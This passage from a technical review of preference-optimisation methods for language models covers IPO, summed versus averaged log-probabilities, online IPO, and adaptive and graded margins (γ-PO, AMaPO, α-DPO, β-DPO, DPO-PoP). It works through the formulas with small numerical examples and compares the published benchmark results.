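The target is also the same for every pair. When one summary is better than its rival by a single word, the ratio of their probabilities must rise to about 148 times its value under the reference model, the same increase as for a polite summary paired with an abusive one. The formula (2p − 1)/(2τ) gives near-ties a smaller gap only if several annotators label the same pair or the model generalises across similar pairs. Some later methods instead regress the gap onto graded score differences.

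### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

Azar and colleagues use the probability of the whole response, so the log-probabilities in ρ are sums over tokens. Some software averages them instead, which changes the total log-ratio difference required for a given τ. The table shows this total for two responses of 200 tokens each.

| τ | Required total, summed | Required total, averaged |
|---|---|---|
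| 0.1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 5 |

For responses of this length, averaging at τ = 20 is equivalent to summing at τ = 0.1. The conversion factor is the response length, so no single conversion works for a whole dataset. Averaging also lets a long response move further from the reference than a short one, so the result no longer solves the KL-penalised objective that IPO came from.

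At τ = 0.1, averaging practically removes the limit on the gap that a user might have chosen IPO for. The target becomes a difference of 5 per token. If the winner's tokens start with an average log-probability of −0.8, that average can rise by at most 0.8, so the loser's would have to fall by at least 4.2. Ordinary pairs don't get near that. Between per-token gaps of −0.5 and 0.5, the push varies only from 11 to 9, so every pair counts about equally and the loss keeps widening all the gaps.

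The public record of which libraries did this is incomplete. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page for version 0.9.4 of the TRL library states that IPO averages the log-likelihoods of the response "as per the paper", while DPO sums them. The published formulas contain no such average. The page also describes β as the reciprocal of the target gap, which implies a target gap of 1/β, but the published target is half that. The page lists a default β of 0.1.

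The explanation was gone from the page by TRL version 1.10. Hugging Face now describes IPO there in one sentence that doesn't mention summing or averaging, and lists a length-normalised version of the DPO loss as a separate option. The documentation doesn't show whether the IPO code changed too. In an undated blog post, *RLHF and alternatives*, Argilla told readers to install TRL's development version for IPO because of a "discrepancy", which suggests that an early release needed a correction.

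Other libraries have the same ambiguity. PyTorch's torchtune documentation describes an IPO loss that follows a particular version of TRL's code and takes log-probabilities as input, so they are summed or averaged elsewhere. Twinkle's *DPO Loss* page lists IPO, hinge and ordinary DPO losses that share one β parameter, set to 0.1 in its example. Comparing published IPO results requires knowing how the code computed log-probabilities, since the same β can produce targets that differ by a factor of several hundred.

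### What the loss leaves free

IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but doesn't constrain the rest of the model's output. Suppose three responses each have a reference probability of 1/3, and the dataset only compares the first two, with the first always winning. At τ = 1, a model that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33 has almost no loss. A model with probabilities of 0.006, 0.004 and 0.99 also has almost no loss, though it almost always writes the third response, which no annotator has seen.

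Azar and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the dataset's distribution covers every response the reference model could generate. A real dataset usually contains only two of the many possible responses to each prompt. In practice, the model starts at the reference and generalises from the training data, which usually keeps it from solutions like the second one, but the loss doesn't rule them out.

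Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that when the reference model covers the possible responses too poorly, some policy minimises IPO's loss exactly and still has an infinite KL divergence from the reference. The KL penalty that motivated IPO then doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference.

They give the construction for DPO, but they rely on the same idea for IPO. If the reference model never generates the third of three responses, and DPO learns rewards for the other two that are each 0.01 too low, then with β = 0.1 both of their probabilities are about 10% below the correct values. The missing probability goes to the third response, whose reference probability is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite.

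Language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the divergence is finite, but it can still be large. If the reference log-probability of the third response were −200, moving that 10% to it would produce a KL divergence of about 19.

RLHF avoids this by measuring the KL divergence on the model's own responses during training. Song and colleagues prove that this divergence stays below 2R/β if the reward model's outputs never exceed R in absolute value. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO. It needs new responses from the model but no new labels. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, HyPO cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. They didn't test adding this penalty to IPO.

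### Online IPO

Training on a model's own responses is another way to cover them. In online IPO, Calandriello and colleagues sample two new responses from the current model for each prompt and use a separate preference model to estimate the probability p that the first is better. They apply the IPO loss in both directions, weighted by p and 1 − p. The target for the pair is then (2p − 1)/(2τ), which is close to zero for a near-tie. The offline loss uses the same target for every pair.

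Offline IPO trains the model to maximise its win rate against a fixed set of responses, while online IPO trains it against its own responses. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the online solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each player is rewarded for its win rate against the other and penalised for distance from the reference model. At the equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Calandriello and colleagues also found that online DPO doesn't generally share this solution.

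In a test of online methods for summarising news articles, online IPO won 61% of comparisons against online DPO, 61% against a hinge loss with a reference model, and 79% against ordinary reinforcement learning. IPO-MD, a variant that samples from a mixture of the current and reference models, tied with online IPO. The test used a 770-million-parameter model and a preference model trained on 92,820 comparisons. PaLM 2 judged the summaries on 2,000 prompts for each pairing of three random seeds.

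The lead over DPO is fairly convincing for this task. Calandriello and colleagues chose each method's best setting from five values of τ between 0.1 and 10, so the different scales of the two losses probably don't explain the lead. The 79% is less reliable, because they selected the other methods' checkpoints by how well those checkpoints did against that same reinforcement learning model. IPO and DPO performed similarly at low τ, but IPO's score fell much faster at high τ, as expected from its smaller gaps. The experiment covers one small model and one task.

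### How sampling changes the solution

IPO's solution depends on v(y), the average win rate against the sampled responses, so changing what we sample can change which response gets the highest probability. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed sampling distribution always gives the highest probability to a response that beats every other.

Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. If we sample the three equally, A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 66%. At τ = 0.1 and with a uniform reference, IPO makes B almost five times as likely as A, though most people prefer A to B. A overtakes B only if C makes up less than about 2% of the samples.

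For any set of preferences with an overall winner, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank that winner first. The distributions that Chen, He and colleagues construct for this favour better responses. They also show that IPO preserves the preference order under any sampling distribution if, whenever A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. Bradley–Terry preferences always have this property. IPO doesn't assume Bradley–Terry, but its rankings are most predictable when a similar condition holds.

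Sampling better responses can also make the model less varied. Two good answers both beat a terrible one almost every time, so IPO separates them mostly through comparisons between good answers. For example, if three responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of 1, 0 and −4, then with equal sampling and τ = 0.1, IPO makes the best response about 4.9 times as likely as the second. The ratio rises to 8.1 if the worst response makes up only a tenth of the samples and the other two share the rest equally.

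This effect can build up when developers train in rounds, sampling from the latest model and using it as the new reference. IPO limits how far the model moves from its current reference, so each new reference lets it move further. In the two-response case, each round adds 0.5/τ to the log-odds of the preferred response. Ten rounds at τ = 1 bring its probability to 0.993, the same as one round at τ = 0.1.

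Chen, He and colleagues prove that the probability of the top response approaches 1 when the reference is always the latest model and preferences rank responses consistently. If preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, the model can keep oscillating. Keeping part of the original reference, raising τ or mixing in older responses makes both outcomes less likely. Chen, He and colleagues also give a condition under which training always converges, and they found broadly the same problems in DPO.

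The theory was checked in simulations built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. Each simulation tracked the probabilities of four responses over 3,000 rounds, using 118 circular sets of preferences and 4,924 ordered ones. A formula generated the preferences from the scores, using a randomly chosen quality for each pair, and no language model was trained. Stronger feedback produced larger oscillations when preferences were circular and less variety when they were ordered. The simulations support the mathematics, but they don't show how many rounds a real model would take to collapse.

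## Margins computed from the model during training

Adaptive margins vary from pair to pair, as ODPO's offsets do, but they need no outside scores. Before each update, the training code computes each pair's margin from that pair's current reward gap.

When the gap is small or negative, γ-PO lowers the margin on the assumption that the label is doubtful, while AMaPO raises it on the assumption that the model has yet to learn the preference.

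### γ-PO: larger margins for wider gaps

Sun and colleagues plotted the reward gaps of a Mistral model under SimPO on UltraFeedback. The mean gap was 0.18, with a tenth of pairs below −0.37 and a tenth above 0.84. With a fixed margin of 0.3, a pair with a gap of −0.37 has a gradient weight of 0.66, and a pair with a gap of 0.84 has a weight of 0.37, so most pairs affect training about equally.

Sun and colleagues interpret small gaps as ambiguous preferences. In their example, advice to go hiking (0.9) scores slightly higher than advice to stretch (0.8), while advice to talk to friends (0.8) scores much higher than advice to drink (0.1). But these scores measure quality, while γ-PO uses likelihoods. If a model is equally likely to write either reply in the second pair, the gap is zero, even though no annotator would hesitate to choose between them.

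γ-PO shares out a base margin γ₀ among n pairs so that the margins still average γ₀. It chooses the margins m_i that minimise

average of −log σ(Δ_i − m_i) + τ · KL(p ‖ uniform), where p_i = m_i / (n · γ₀)

The first term is lowest when pairs with wide gaps get more of the total margin, because a larger margin adds less to their loss. The second term pushes the margins towards equality with strength τ. The printed formula has the wrong sign on this term, but the gradient in the appendix is right. The calculation covers 256 pairs, supplementing the current batch with a queue of recent gaps. The algorithm fixes the margins before it updates the model, which implies that no gradient flows through them.

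Setting the derivative to zero gives

m_i = C · exp(−(γ₀/τ) · σ(m_i − Δ_i))

with the same C for every pair. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the largest margin can't exceed the smallest by more than a factor of exp(γ₀/τ). Sun and colleagues don't state this limit, but it follows from their gradient. The last column below applies it to their published settings. The other columns are win rates in per cent.

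| Model | Length-controlled, SimPO | Length-controlled, γ-PO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, γ-PO | Largest possible spread of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 54.3 | 55.4 | 31.5 | 37.3 | 4.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 29.3 | 31.2 | 20.7 | 22.9 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 62.0 | 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 33.3 | 39.0 | 59.0 | 64.8 | 10.5% |

These gains are surprisingly large for margins that hardly vary. If the listed γ₀ values are ratios of γ to β, the possible spread is wider, from 4% for Mistral to 172% for Qwen, but Mistral's margins would still be almost constant. Mistral's improvement may come partly from the base margin, since Sun and colleagues used 0.15 for γ-PO but searched only 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0 for SimPO.

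Nearly equal margins also did better in a sweep of τ on Gemma. A larger τ allows less variation in the margins, and scores rose until τ reached 20 and then fell. The 4.4% average improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative gain over the best competing method on each measure, not a gain of 4.4 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also applied their rule to DPO. Length-controlled win rates rose by 1.0 point on Llama, 1.3 on Mistral, 2.8 on Gemma and 2.1 on Qwen. Standard DPO has no margin besides the reference margin, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting a positive margin from the effect of adding one. The rule added less than 1% to average training time for both DPO and SimPO.

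### AMaPO: larger margins for wrongly ranked pairs

In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) argue that existing margins misallocate gradient weight in two ways. A correctly ranked pair keeps a large weight if its gap is still below its margin, which they call overfitting. A wrongly ranked pair, whose gap is negative, gets a small weight if its margin is even more negative, which they call underfitting. DPO can cause both problems because its reference margin can be positive or negative, while SimPO can cause only overfitting because γ is always positive. Overfitting here refers to how gradient weight is distributed during training, and doesn't by itself mean poor performance on new data.

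AMaPO keeps SimPO's length-averaged rewards and replaces γ. If μ is the mean reward gap in the batch and s is the standard deviation, the margin is

d = max(μ · (μ − Δ) / s, 0)

m = β · exp(d) if d is positive, and 0 otherwise

When μ is positive, pairs above the batch mean get no margin, and pairs below it get a margin that grows with their distance from the mean. A stop-gradient keeps m constant when the loss is differentiated. Without it, the model could reduce the loss by changing the batch statistics instead of ranking the pair better.

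The formula doesn't quite match the diagnosis. It gives a margin to any pair whose gap is below the batch mean, even if the model ranks every pair correctly.

The margin also jumps from zero to at least β as soon as a pair falls below the mean. With SimPO's reward, a margin of that size requires the geometric mean of the winner's token probabilities to be at least 2.72 times the loser's, compared with 2.23 times in the strictest setting that Meng and colleagues published for SimPO.

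The rule reverses when the batch mean μ is negative. The product μ · (μ − Δ) is then positive only for pairs above the mean, so the better-ranked pairs get the margins. This could happen early in training, when the model still ranks many pairs wrongly.

### Three pairs under both rules

Suppose a batch contains three pairs: one clearly right with a gap of 2, one near-tie with a gap of 0.1, and one clearly wrong with a gap of −1.5. The mean gap is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 1.43. SimPO and γ-PO use a base margin of 1, and AMaPO uses β = 2. The table gives each pair's gradient weight, with its margin in brackets.

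| Method | Clearly right | Near-tie | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.12 (0) | 0.48 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| SimPO | 0.27 (1) | 0.71 (1) | 0.92 (1) |
| γ-PO, τ = 10 | 0.28 (1.04) | 0.71 (0.99) | 0.92 (0.97) |
| γ-PO, τ = 1 | 0.34 (1.32) | 0.70 (0.93) | 0.90 (0.75) |
| AMaPO | 0.12 (0) | 0.87 (2.03) | 0.98 (2.54) |

γ-PO is almost indistinguishable from SimPO at τ = 10, the value Sun and colleagues used for Llama and Mistral. At τ = 1, it moves some weight towards confident pairs, raising the clearly right pair's share of the total from 14% to 17%. The clearly wrong pair keeps the largest weight at every τ, because γ-PO's margin always grows more slowly than the gap.

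AMaPO cuts the clearly right pair's share to 6%. The near-tie gains the most, rising to 44% of the total weight from 37% under SimPO and 34% without a margin. The clearly wrong pair's share is 50%, down from 58% without a margin, because its weight was already high and can't exceed 1. So AMaPO puts much of the extra weight on near-ties, the pairs that Sun and colleagues trust least. If the near-tie's gap were 0.3 with the same batch statistics, its margin would disappear and its weight would fall to 0.43.

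### AMaPO's results

Deng and colleagues tested four models. The table compares AMaPO with SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 win rates and on RM-Bench, which measures how often a model ranks the better of two subtly different responses higher. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Length-controlled, SimPO | Length-controlled, AMaPO | Raw, SimPO | Raw, AMaPO | RM-Bench, SimPO | RM-Bench, AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
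| Llama-3-Base | 22.0 | 26.4 | 20.3 | 21.4 | 56.9 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-Base | 21.5 | 24.3 | 20.8 | 20.6 | 56.5 | 58.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 35.1 | 54.9 | 55.5 |

The length-controlled gains are useful, but raw win rates barely changed. AMaPO's responses were shorter than SimPO's on all four models, by about 200 tokens on Llama-3-Base, and the length correction favors shorter responses. Deng and colleagues say they tuned every baseline thoroughly. However, SimPO's win rates on both Mistral models match those reported by Meng and colleagues to the decimal, as do DPO's on all four models. Deng and colleagues may have copied the published figures, in which case differences in evaluation could account for some of the smaller gains.

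The improvement in ranking is also modest. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the better response has the worse style, AMaPO ranked between 15.9% and 25.4% correctly, far below the 50% expected by chance. It beat SimPO on these pairs for three of the four models. DPO did worse, ranking 12.9% to 18.7% of the hard pairs correctly, although it ranked about 90% of the easy pairs correctly.

Deng and colleagues tested for overfitting with UltraFeedback pairs that contained new prompts, responses from new models, or both. With new response models, AMaPO led SimPO by 7.5 points on Mistral-Base and 5.4 on Mistral-Instruct, but the two were within a point of each other on both Llama models. On familiar prompts and response models, AMaPO led on the Mistral models and trailed slightly on the Llama models. Any reduction in overfitting from AMaPO therefore appears only in the Mistral models.

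The ablations are harder to reconcile with the theory. AMaPO's central idea is to protect correctly ranked pairs from further training by setting the margin to zero for pairs above the mean. On Llama-3-Instruct, removing this zero margin raised the length-controlled win rate from 46.1% to 48.6% and the raw win rate from 41.3% to 45.0%, although the score on another chat benchmark fell. Removing the exponential also raised both win rates on this model. On Llama-3-Base, each change lowered both win rates.

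AMaPO's performance also depends on batch size. Llama-3-Base's length-controlled win rate fell from 27.9% to 26.4% to 22.1% as the number of pairs used to compute the margins rose from 16 to 32 to 64. The largest batch should estimate the mean best, and it gave the highest accuracy on hard RM-Bench pairs, but it removed nearly all of AMaPO's lead over SimPO. Deng and colleagues suggest that too much emphasis on hard pairs makes the model's output distribution too sharp. They also found that AMaPO scored below SimPO on the MATH benchmark with all four models, and suspect that correctly ranked pairs need a positive margin for mathematics.

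### α-DPO: a margin from two models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, kept the reference model but used it to set the margin. Their method, α-DPO, applies SimPO's loss with

m = γ + α · z

where z is the pair's DPO reward gap in standard deviations from the dataset's mean. It measures how far the trained model has separated the two responses since the start of training, compared with other pairs. Pairs that have moved apart more than average get a larger margin, so α-DPO leans in the same direction as γ-PO. A stop-gradient keeps the margin constant during each update.

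Wu, Wang and colleagues present α-DPO as a bridge between SimPO at α = 0 and DPO at α = 1. The first claim is right, but the second isn't. Let D be β log[π(w | x) / π(l | x)] and let m_ref be the reference margin. Leaving out the standardisation and the length averaging, the quantity inside σ in the loss is

D − γ − α(D − m_ref) = (1 − α)D + α · m_ref − γ

DPO subtracts the reference margin, while α-DPO adds a fraction of it. When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, α-DPO therefore sets a stricter requirement for that pair and DPO sets a looser one. At α = 1, D drops out of the gradient weight, which stays at σ(γ − m_ref) throughout training, however well the model has learned the pair. Small values of α avoid this, and Deng and colleagues searched only values from 0.01 to 0.2.

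The explanation of γ is also doubtful. Wu, Wang and colleagues derive it from a uniform reference model's preference for the winner, but a uniform model gives two responses of the same length the same probability, which would make γ zero. The constant needs a different explanation, such as the one in *RainbowPO*, where the reference model favours every winner by the same amount per token.

The main results reported for α-DPO were a length-controlled win rate of 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and a win rate of 35.7% on Arena-Hard. Later comparisons are less favourable. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tuned both α-DPO and SimPO and found α-DPO ahead on length-controlled win rate in only one of four settings, Llama-3-Instruct v0.2, by 52.4% to 50.7%. It trailed by 0.4 to 4.7 points in the other three, and its raw Arena-Hard win rate was lower in all four. Deng and colleagues found it ahead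 on the two Instruct models and behind on the two Base models.

Jang and colleagues replaced SimPO's γ with a margin from a separate network, trained to distinguish winning responses from losing ones. The margin is larger when the network scores the winning response as more typical of winners than the losing response. This avoids tuning γ but requires training a second model. With length normalisation, the method had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct v0.2, but its win rate was 2.2 to 4.8 points lower in the other three settings.

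### β-DPO: changing the temperature

β-DPO leaves the margin alone and adjusts β. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic's dialogue data. In the low-gap version, both responses came from the original dataset. In the high-gap version, a fine-tuned Pythia model wrote the losing response. On low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. On high-gap data, a larger β helped.

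They therefore set β for each batch from its average DPO reward gap M:

β = β₀ · [1 + α(M − M₀)]

β₀ is the usual setting, often 0.1, and M₀ is a running average of the gaps. A batch with wider gaps than this average gets a larger β. The new β has to be treated as a constant during the update, since training could otherwise reduce the loss by changing β itself.

If β rises by 30%, a pair's gap of 1 becomes 1.3, which is equivalent to giving the pair a margin of −0.3, and its gradient weight falls from 0.27 to 0.21. A gap of −1 becomes −1.3, and that pair's weight rises from 0.73 to 0.79. Wu, Xie and colleagues describe a larger β as more cautious. It holds the model closer to the reference in the long run, but within the batch it shifts gradient weight towards wrongly ranked pairs.

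They chose one β per batch because setting it separately for each pair could make training unstable. They also filter the data by how far each pair's gap is from the average, because they regard very wide gaps as uninformative and strongly negative ones as possible labelling errors. They report improvements of more than 10% on Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. On larger models, Sun and colleagues found smaller gains over DPO, between 0.1 and 1.4 points in length-controlled win rate. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that the method applies a single β to very different pairs, that the formula can make β negative, and that filtering may discard useful data.

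### When the model sets its own targets

A strongly negative gap can mean that either the model or the label is wrong. A rule that uses only the gap can't distinguish these cases, so if it helps in one, it does harm in the other.

Suppose a model has learned a preference well and gives correctly labeled pairs a gap of 2, but a tenth of the labels are flipped, so those pairs have a gap of −2. Without a margin, the flipped pairs receive 45% of the total gradient weight. A fixed margin of 1 reduces this to 28%, and γ-PO with τ = 1 reduces it to 27%. AMaPO raises it to 48%. With β = 2, each flipped pair gets a margin of 243, which would dominate training if the gradient weight had no upper limit.

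If the labels are right and the model misranks about a tenth of the pairs, the same percentages measure useful correction. Almost half of AMaPO's training effort goes to correcting these errors. γ-PO lowers the margin on the misranked pairs, so the model takes longer to correct them, which in turn keeps their margins low. This feedback is weak because γ-PO limits its margins.

α-DPO has a similar loop, since a pair that training has already separated gets a larger margin and is then separated further. If the margin grew as fast as the gap, the push would never fade.

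Sun and colleagues tested γ-PO on Mistral-Instruct with randomly flipped labels. Each score below is the mean of the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard win rate, in per cent. The third row is SimPO with label smoothing, and the fourth is SimPO with β-DPO's rule.

| Method | Original labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
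| γ-PO | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 4.3 |
| SimPO with label smoothing | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| SimPO with β-DPO's rule | 27.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 3.3 |

γ-PO had the highest score at every noise level, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence of robustness. But it also lost the most as noise increased, and its lead over SimPO was larger with the original labels than with flipped ones. It started ahead and stayed ahead, without showing any particular resistance to wrong labels. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels could affect AMaPO's estimate of the right margin, and leave better estimates to future work.

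## Fixed or graded: comparisons on the same data

Adaptive margins can't distinguish a wrong label from a preference the model has yet to learn. Scores from annotators or a separate reward model can help distinguish them if the scores are accurate. A fixed margin doesn't use scores, so score errors can't affect it.

### What a grade adds to a label

With enough labels on every pair, grades would be unnecessary, because the split of votes would show the strength of each preference. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and a precise estimate takes many more. With n labels and a win probability p, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)). Reducing it to 0.5 takes 16 labels if the true difference is 0, 38 if it is 2, and about 600 if it is 5, because nearly every label is then the same.

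*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares error bounds for learning with and without rating differences. The known bounds for learning from labels alone grow exponentially with the largest possible reward, while the bounds with sufficiently accurate ratings grow only polynomially. These are upper bounds on the error, so they suggest where ratings could help most but don't measure how much they help on a real dataset.

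Human grades do carry information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored two responses separately for helpfulness, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Because annotators made both judgements in the same task, part of the correlation may only show that they were consistent with themselves.

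### Noisy grades and unequal steps

Different annotators agreed much less. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, and excluded the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878 only because these steps removed most of the disagreement. The cleaned data also contain few of the near-ties on which fixed and graded margins differ most.

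The steps of a rating scale don't measure equal amounts of preference either. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. An offset based on those scores would treat such pairs as ties. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also found that reward models trained on preferences inferred from separate ratings performed worse than those trained on direct comparisons.

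Even perfect ratings must be converted into log-probabilities, and the rating scale does not determine the conversion factor. RDPO, one of the methods that Viano and colleagues propose, subtracts (β/β₁) · d from the reward gap, where d is the rating difference and β₁ sets how much to trust the ratings. They set both β and β₁ to 0.1, which makes the factor 1 and RDPO the same as ODPO with the raw score difference as its offset. A rating difference of 2 then requires a log-ratio difference of 20. With β₁ at 1/40, it requires 80.

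Viano and colleagues tested both settings on Llama 3.1 8B after swapping the scores of the two responses in 10% or 30% of the training pairs. They left the preference labels unchanged, so the test covers errors in the scores but not in the labels. Performance fell quickly with β₁ at 1/40 and hardly changed at 1/10.

The offsets may explain this. At the milder setting, a swapped pair with a rating difference of 2 gets an offset of −2 and a starting weight of 0.12, so training on it still favours the right order, though weakly. At the stronger setting, its offset is −8 and its weight is practically zero, while an unswapped pair has to reach a gap of 8. Viano and colleagues conclude that however bad the ratings are, some β₁ makes RDPO at least as good as DPO. But this guarantee is weak because a very large β₁ turns RDPO into DPO, and users still have to find out how far to trust their ratings.

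### Asking which preference is stronger

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rating scale with a second comparison. An annotator sees two preference pairs, possibly from different prompts, and decides which preference is stronger. The idea comes from MACBETH, a decision analysis method that builds a numerical scale from people's comparisons of differences.

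Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker pair's current reward gap as the margin for the stronger pair:

loss = −log σ(Δ_strong − m), where m is Δ_weak limited to between 0 and 10

If the weaker pair has a gap of 0.8, the stronger pair gets a margin of 0.8. This margin comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, and no gradient flows through it, so each comparison updates the model only through the stronger pair.

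In most runs, Chittepu and colleagues decided which preference was stronger by using score differences in UltraFeedback, whose scores come from language models, and then discarded the scores. They used no comparisons made by people in any run. Iterative sampling, one of their two ways of building the comparisons, matches every pair with two weaker ones, so weak and strong preferences get similar amounts of training. Random sampling, the other, matches pairs at random, so a preference stronger than 90% of the others is about nine times as likely to be trained on as one stronger than 10%.

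The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over six random seeds, with β = 0.1 throughout. The reward model UltraRM compared each method's responses with plain DPO's. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Reward accuracy | UltraRM win rate over DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no margin | 71.2 | – | 11.7 ± 0.7 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 ± 0.3 | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
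| Score difference as margin | 71.9 | 61.3 ± 1.2 | 12.4 ± 0.7 |
| Score difference as loss weight | 72.1 | 53.7 ± 0.6 | 11.0 ± 0.8 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0 | 57.8 ± 0.9 | 12.3 ± 0.7 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1 | 62.4 ± 1.1 | 14.2 ± 1.1 |

The graded margin clearly beat the fixed one according to UltraRM, but their AlpacaEval 2 results overlap. UltraRM is the less independent judge because it was trained on UltraFeedback, the source of the scores that set the graded margins. It agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of 512 prompts. Unless the average score difference happens to be 1, the graded and fixed margins also differ in average size, and a larger average margin lets the trained model move further from the reference model. Setting the fixed margin to the average score difference would have isolated the effect of grading.

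Training for two passes over the data instead of one reversed the ranking. The graded margin's UltraRM win rate fell from 61.3% to 56.1%, while the fixed margin's rose from 54.9% to 57.6% and the loss weight's rose from 53.7% to 59.5%. A comparison after one pass can therefore favour whichever method learns fastest.

A smaller experiment better supports graded margins. Chittepu and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs and had GPT-4.1-mini make the comparisons for DPO-PoP. The length-controlled win rate was 7.7% without a margin, 8.4% with the fixed margin, 10.4% with the score-based margin and 11.1% with DPO-PoP. The intervals for the fixed and score-based margins nearly overlap. DPO-PoP's lead over the score-based margin is within the error.

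Some of DPO-PoP's advantage elsewhere comes from extra training. With 7,500 pairs and four comparisons per pair, its random version had an UltraRM win rate of 77%, against 60% for the score-based margin. This 17-point gap is one of the paper's main claims for small datasets. With one comparison per pair, which makes the two training sets equal in size, DPO-PoP reached only 57%. On the full dataset, no baseline matched DPO-PoP even after a second training pass, so extra training can't explain all of its advantage there.

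The methods with the highest reward accuracy didn't generate the best responses. Iterative DPO-PoP ranked 80% of held-out pairs correctly, about 8 points more than any other method, but random DPO-PoP generated better responses with an accuracy of 71%. The iterative version did better on pairs with small score differences and worse on pairs with large ones. Reward accuracy counts all pairs equally, so gains on the close pairs can outweigh losses on pairs where one response is far better. In the 5,000-pair experiment, the loss weight had the highest accuracy, 64.0%, and the lowest UltraRM win rate, 50.7%.

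### One pair, four uses of its score

A score difference can enter the loss as an offset, a weight, a soft label or a regression target. Suppose that the winner's score exceeds the loser's by 2 and that one point of score equals one unit of reward.

As an offset, the difference is subtracted from the gap:

−log σ(Δ − 2)

As a weight, it multiplies the loss. Wang and colleagues call this the scaled Bradley–Terry loss, and it has the same effect as showing the pair twice:

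−2 · log σ(Δ)

A soft label states the probability that the winner is really better. It can be the share of annotators who chose that response, or we can calculate it from the score difference, here σ(2) = 0.88. Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses it for label smoothing, with a share of 0.12 for the reversed label:

−0.88 · log σ(Δ) − 0.12 · log σ(−Δ)

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes another use of the soft label. Its method, GDPO, replaces each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities. In the loss, this just multiplies the gap by 2 × 0.88 − 1, or 0.76:

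−log σ(0.76 · Δ)

As a regression target, the difference is the value that the gap should match:

(Δ − 2)²

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap wider. Negative numbers mean that the loss narrows it.

| Use of the score | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Offset | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
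| Soft label, cDPO | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Soft label, GDPO | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Regression target | 4 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

cDPO and the regression target both settle at a gap of 2. With the other losses, a single label leaves the gap free to grow. GDPO starts with the same push as cDPO but never reverses, so it behaves more like a weight than a label.

The methods also differ in how much they favour this pair over a closer one. At the start of training, the weight and the regression target both give this pair four times the push they give a pair with a score difference of 0.5. For cDPO and GDPO the ratio is about three, and for the offset it is only 1.4. The offset's ratio rises during training, reaching about four once both pairs' gaps are 4.

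With ODPO's logarithm, the offset is log 2, or 0.69, and the push at Δ = 4 is 0.04, the same as with the weight. The two still differ on wrongly ranked pairs, because only the weight can raise the push above 1.

### Weights and offsets

Wang and colleagues compared offsets and weights in reward models built on Llama 3.1 70B. The offsets and weights both used grades of 1, 2 and 3. They trained with each loss twice, starting once from the ordinary chat model and once from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The figures are percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 ranking tasks.

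| Loss | From the chat model | From the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Grade as offset | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Grade as weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

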